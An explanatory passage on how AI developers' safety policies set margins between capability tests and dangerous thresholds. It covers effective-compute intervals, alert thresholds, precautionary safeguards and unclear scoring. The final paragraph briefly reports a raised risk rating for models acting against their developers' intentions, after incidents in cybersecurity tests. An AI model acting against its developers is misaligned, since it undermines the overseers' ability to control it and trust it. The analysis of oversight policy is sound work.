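The companies had written margins into their own policies before the Code existed. Some of the first versions gave numerical margins, measured in *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 is a clear example of a written safety margin. The company would test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew by a factor of 4. It designed the tests to give an early warning, aiming for a factor of 6 in effective compute between the warning and the level of concern. A model that falls just short of the warning at one test has at most 4 times the effective compute by the next, while the dangerous level lies at 6 times. This leaves a safety factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for training that continues during the tests.

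This arithmetic works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation. If a model could acquire a dangerous skill abruptly, a factor of 6 in computation might leave almost no safety margin in ability. Better tools and further training can also make a finished model more capable, so the policy required repeating the tests every three months.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted similar intervals, and later versions of all three policies relied less on fixed numbers:

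| Company | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | tests at every 4-fold increase in effective compute and every 3 months, with a 6-fold buffer (2023) | full assessment after a 4-fold increase or 6 months of other improvements, with a forecast of further gains (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | tests at every 6-fold increase and every 3 months of further training, with an "adequate" buffer (2024) | regular tests with an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level (2025) |
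| OpenAI | tests at every 2-fold increase or major advance in methods (2023) | tests before major launches, with "indicative thresholds" that suggest a danger level may have been reached (2025) |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its alert threshold by time, so that the alert should trigger when a model might reach the dangerous level before the company next runs its tests. The margin then depends on how fast models are improving and how often the company tests. This is sensible in principle, since a fast-moving hazard needs a larger margin, but an outsider cannot calculate the margin without both figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses its indicative thresholds as a first screen, which can lead to closer study by experts.

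In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes its policy as a commitment to test models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. The first of its two tiers for cyberattacks covers models that give useful help to attackers, and the second covers models that can conduct whole operations by themselves with new methods. The company placed Mythos 5.1 in the first tier but judged that it was approaching the second. It added safeguards for the public version without waiting for the model to reach the second tier, which created a safety margin in practice, though not a numerical one.

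Even a scored test may leave the threshold unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the second biology threshold, but complains that nobody has said what higher score would have reached it. In the exercise, experts graded plans written by teams working with the model, and no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated threshold, readers can't tell whether the margin is thin, as it would be with a threshold of 4, or wide, as it would be with 8.

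### When a company cannot rule out the danger

A developer with an uncertain test result has to risk applying safeguards that are either too strict or too weak. In several cases, companies have applied the stricter safeguards without having shown that a model needed them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection for the first time, as a precaution, because Claude Opus 4 had advanced knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The protection included filters on requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day,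 did not receive it.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The system card reported no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Google DeepMind responded more mildly in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level. The company planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

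Like the Seldonian safety test, these decisions require evidence that a model is safe, but they don't specify a failure probability δ. None of the three stated how likely a dangerous model would be to pass as safe, so nobody can tell how cautious the rule is.

The same kind of doubt led Anthropic to widen its biology filter for Fable 5 before working out the exceptions. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but wrote in June 2026 that it was no longer certain this was enough. Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and someone could apply the same skill to dangerous viruses.

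In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company believed that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it chose the higher one because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1 in September.
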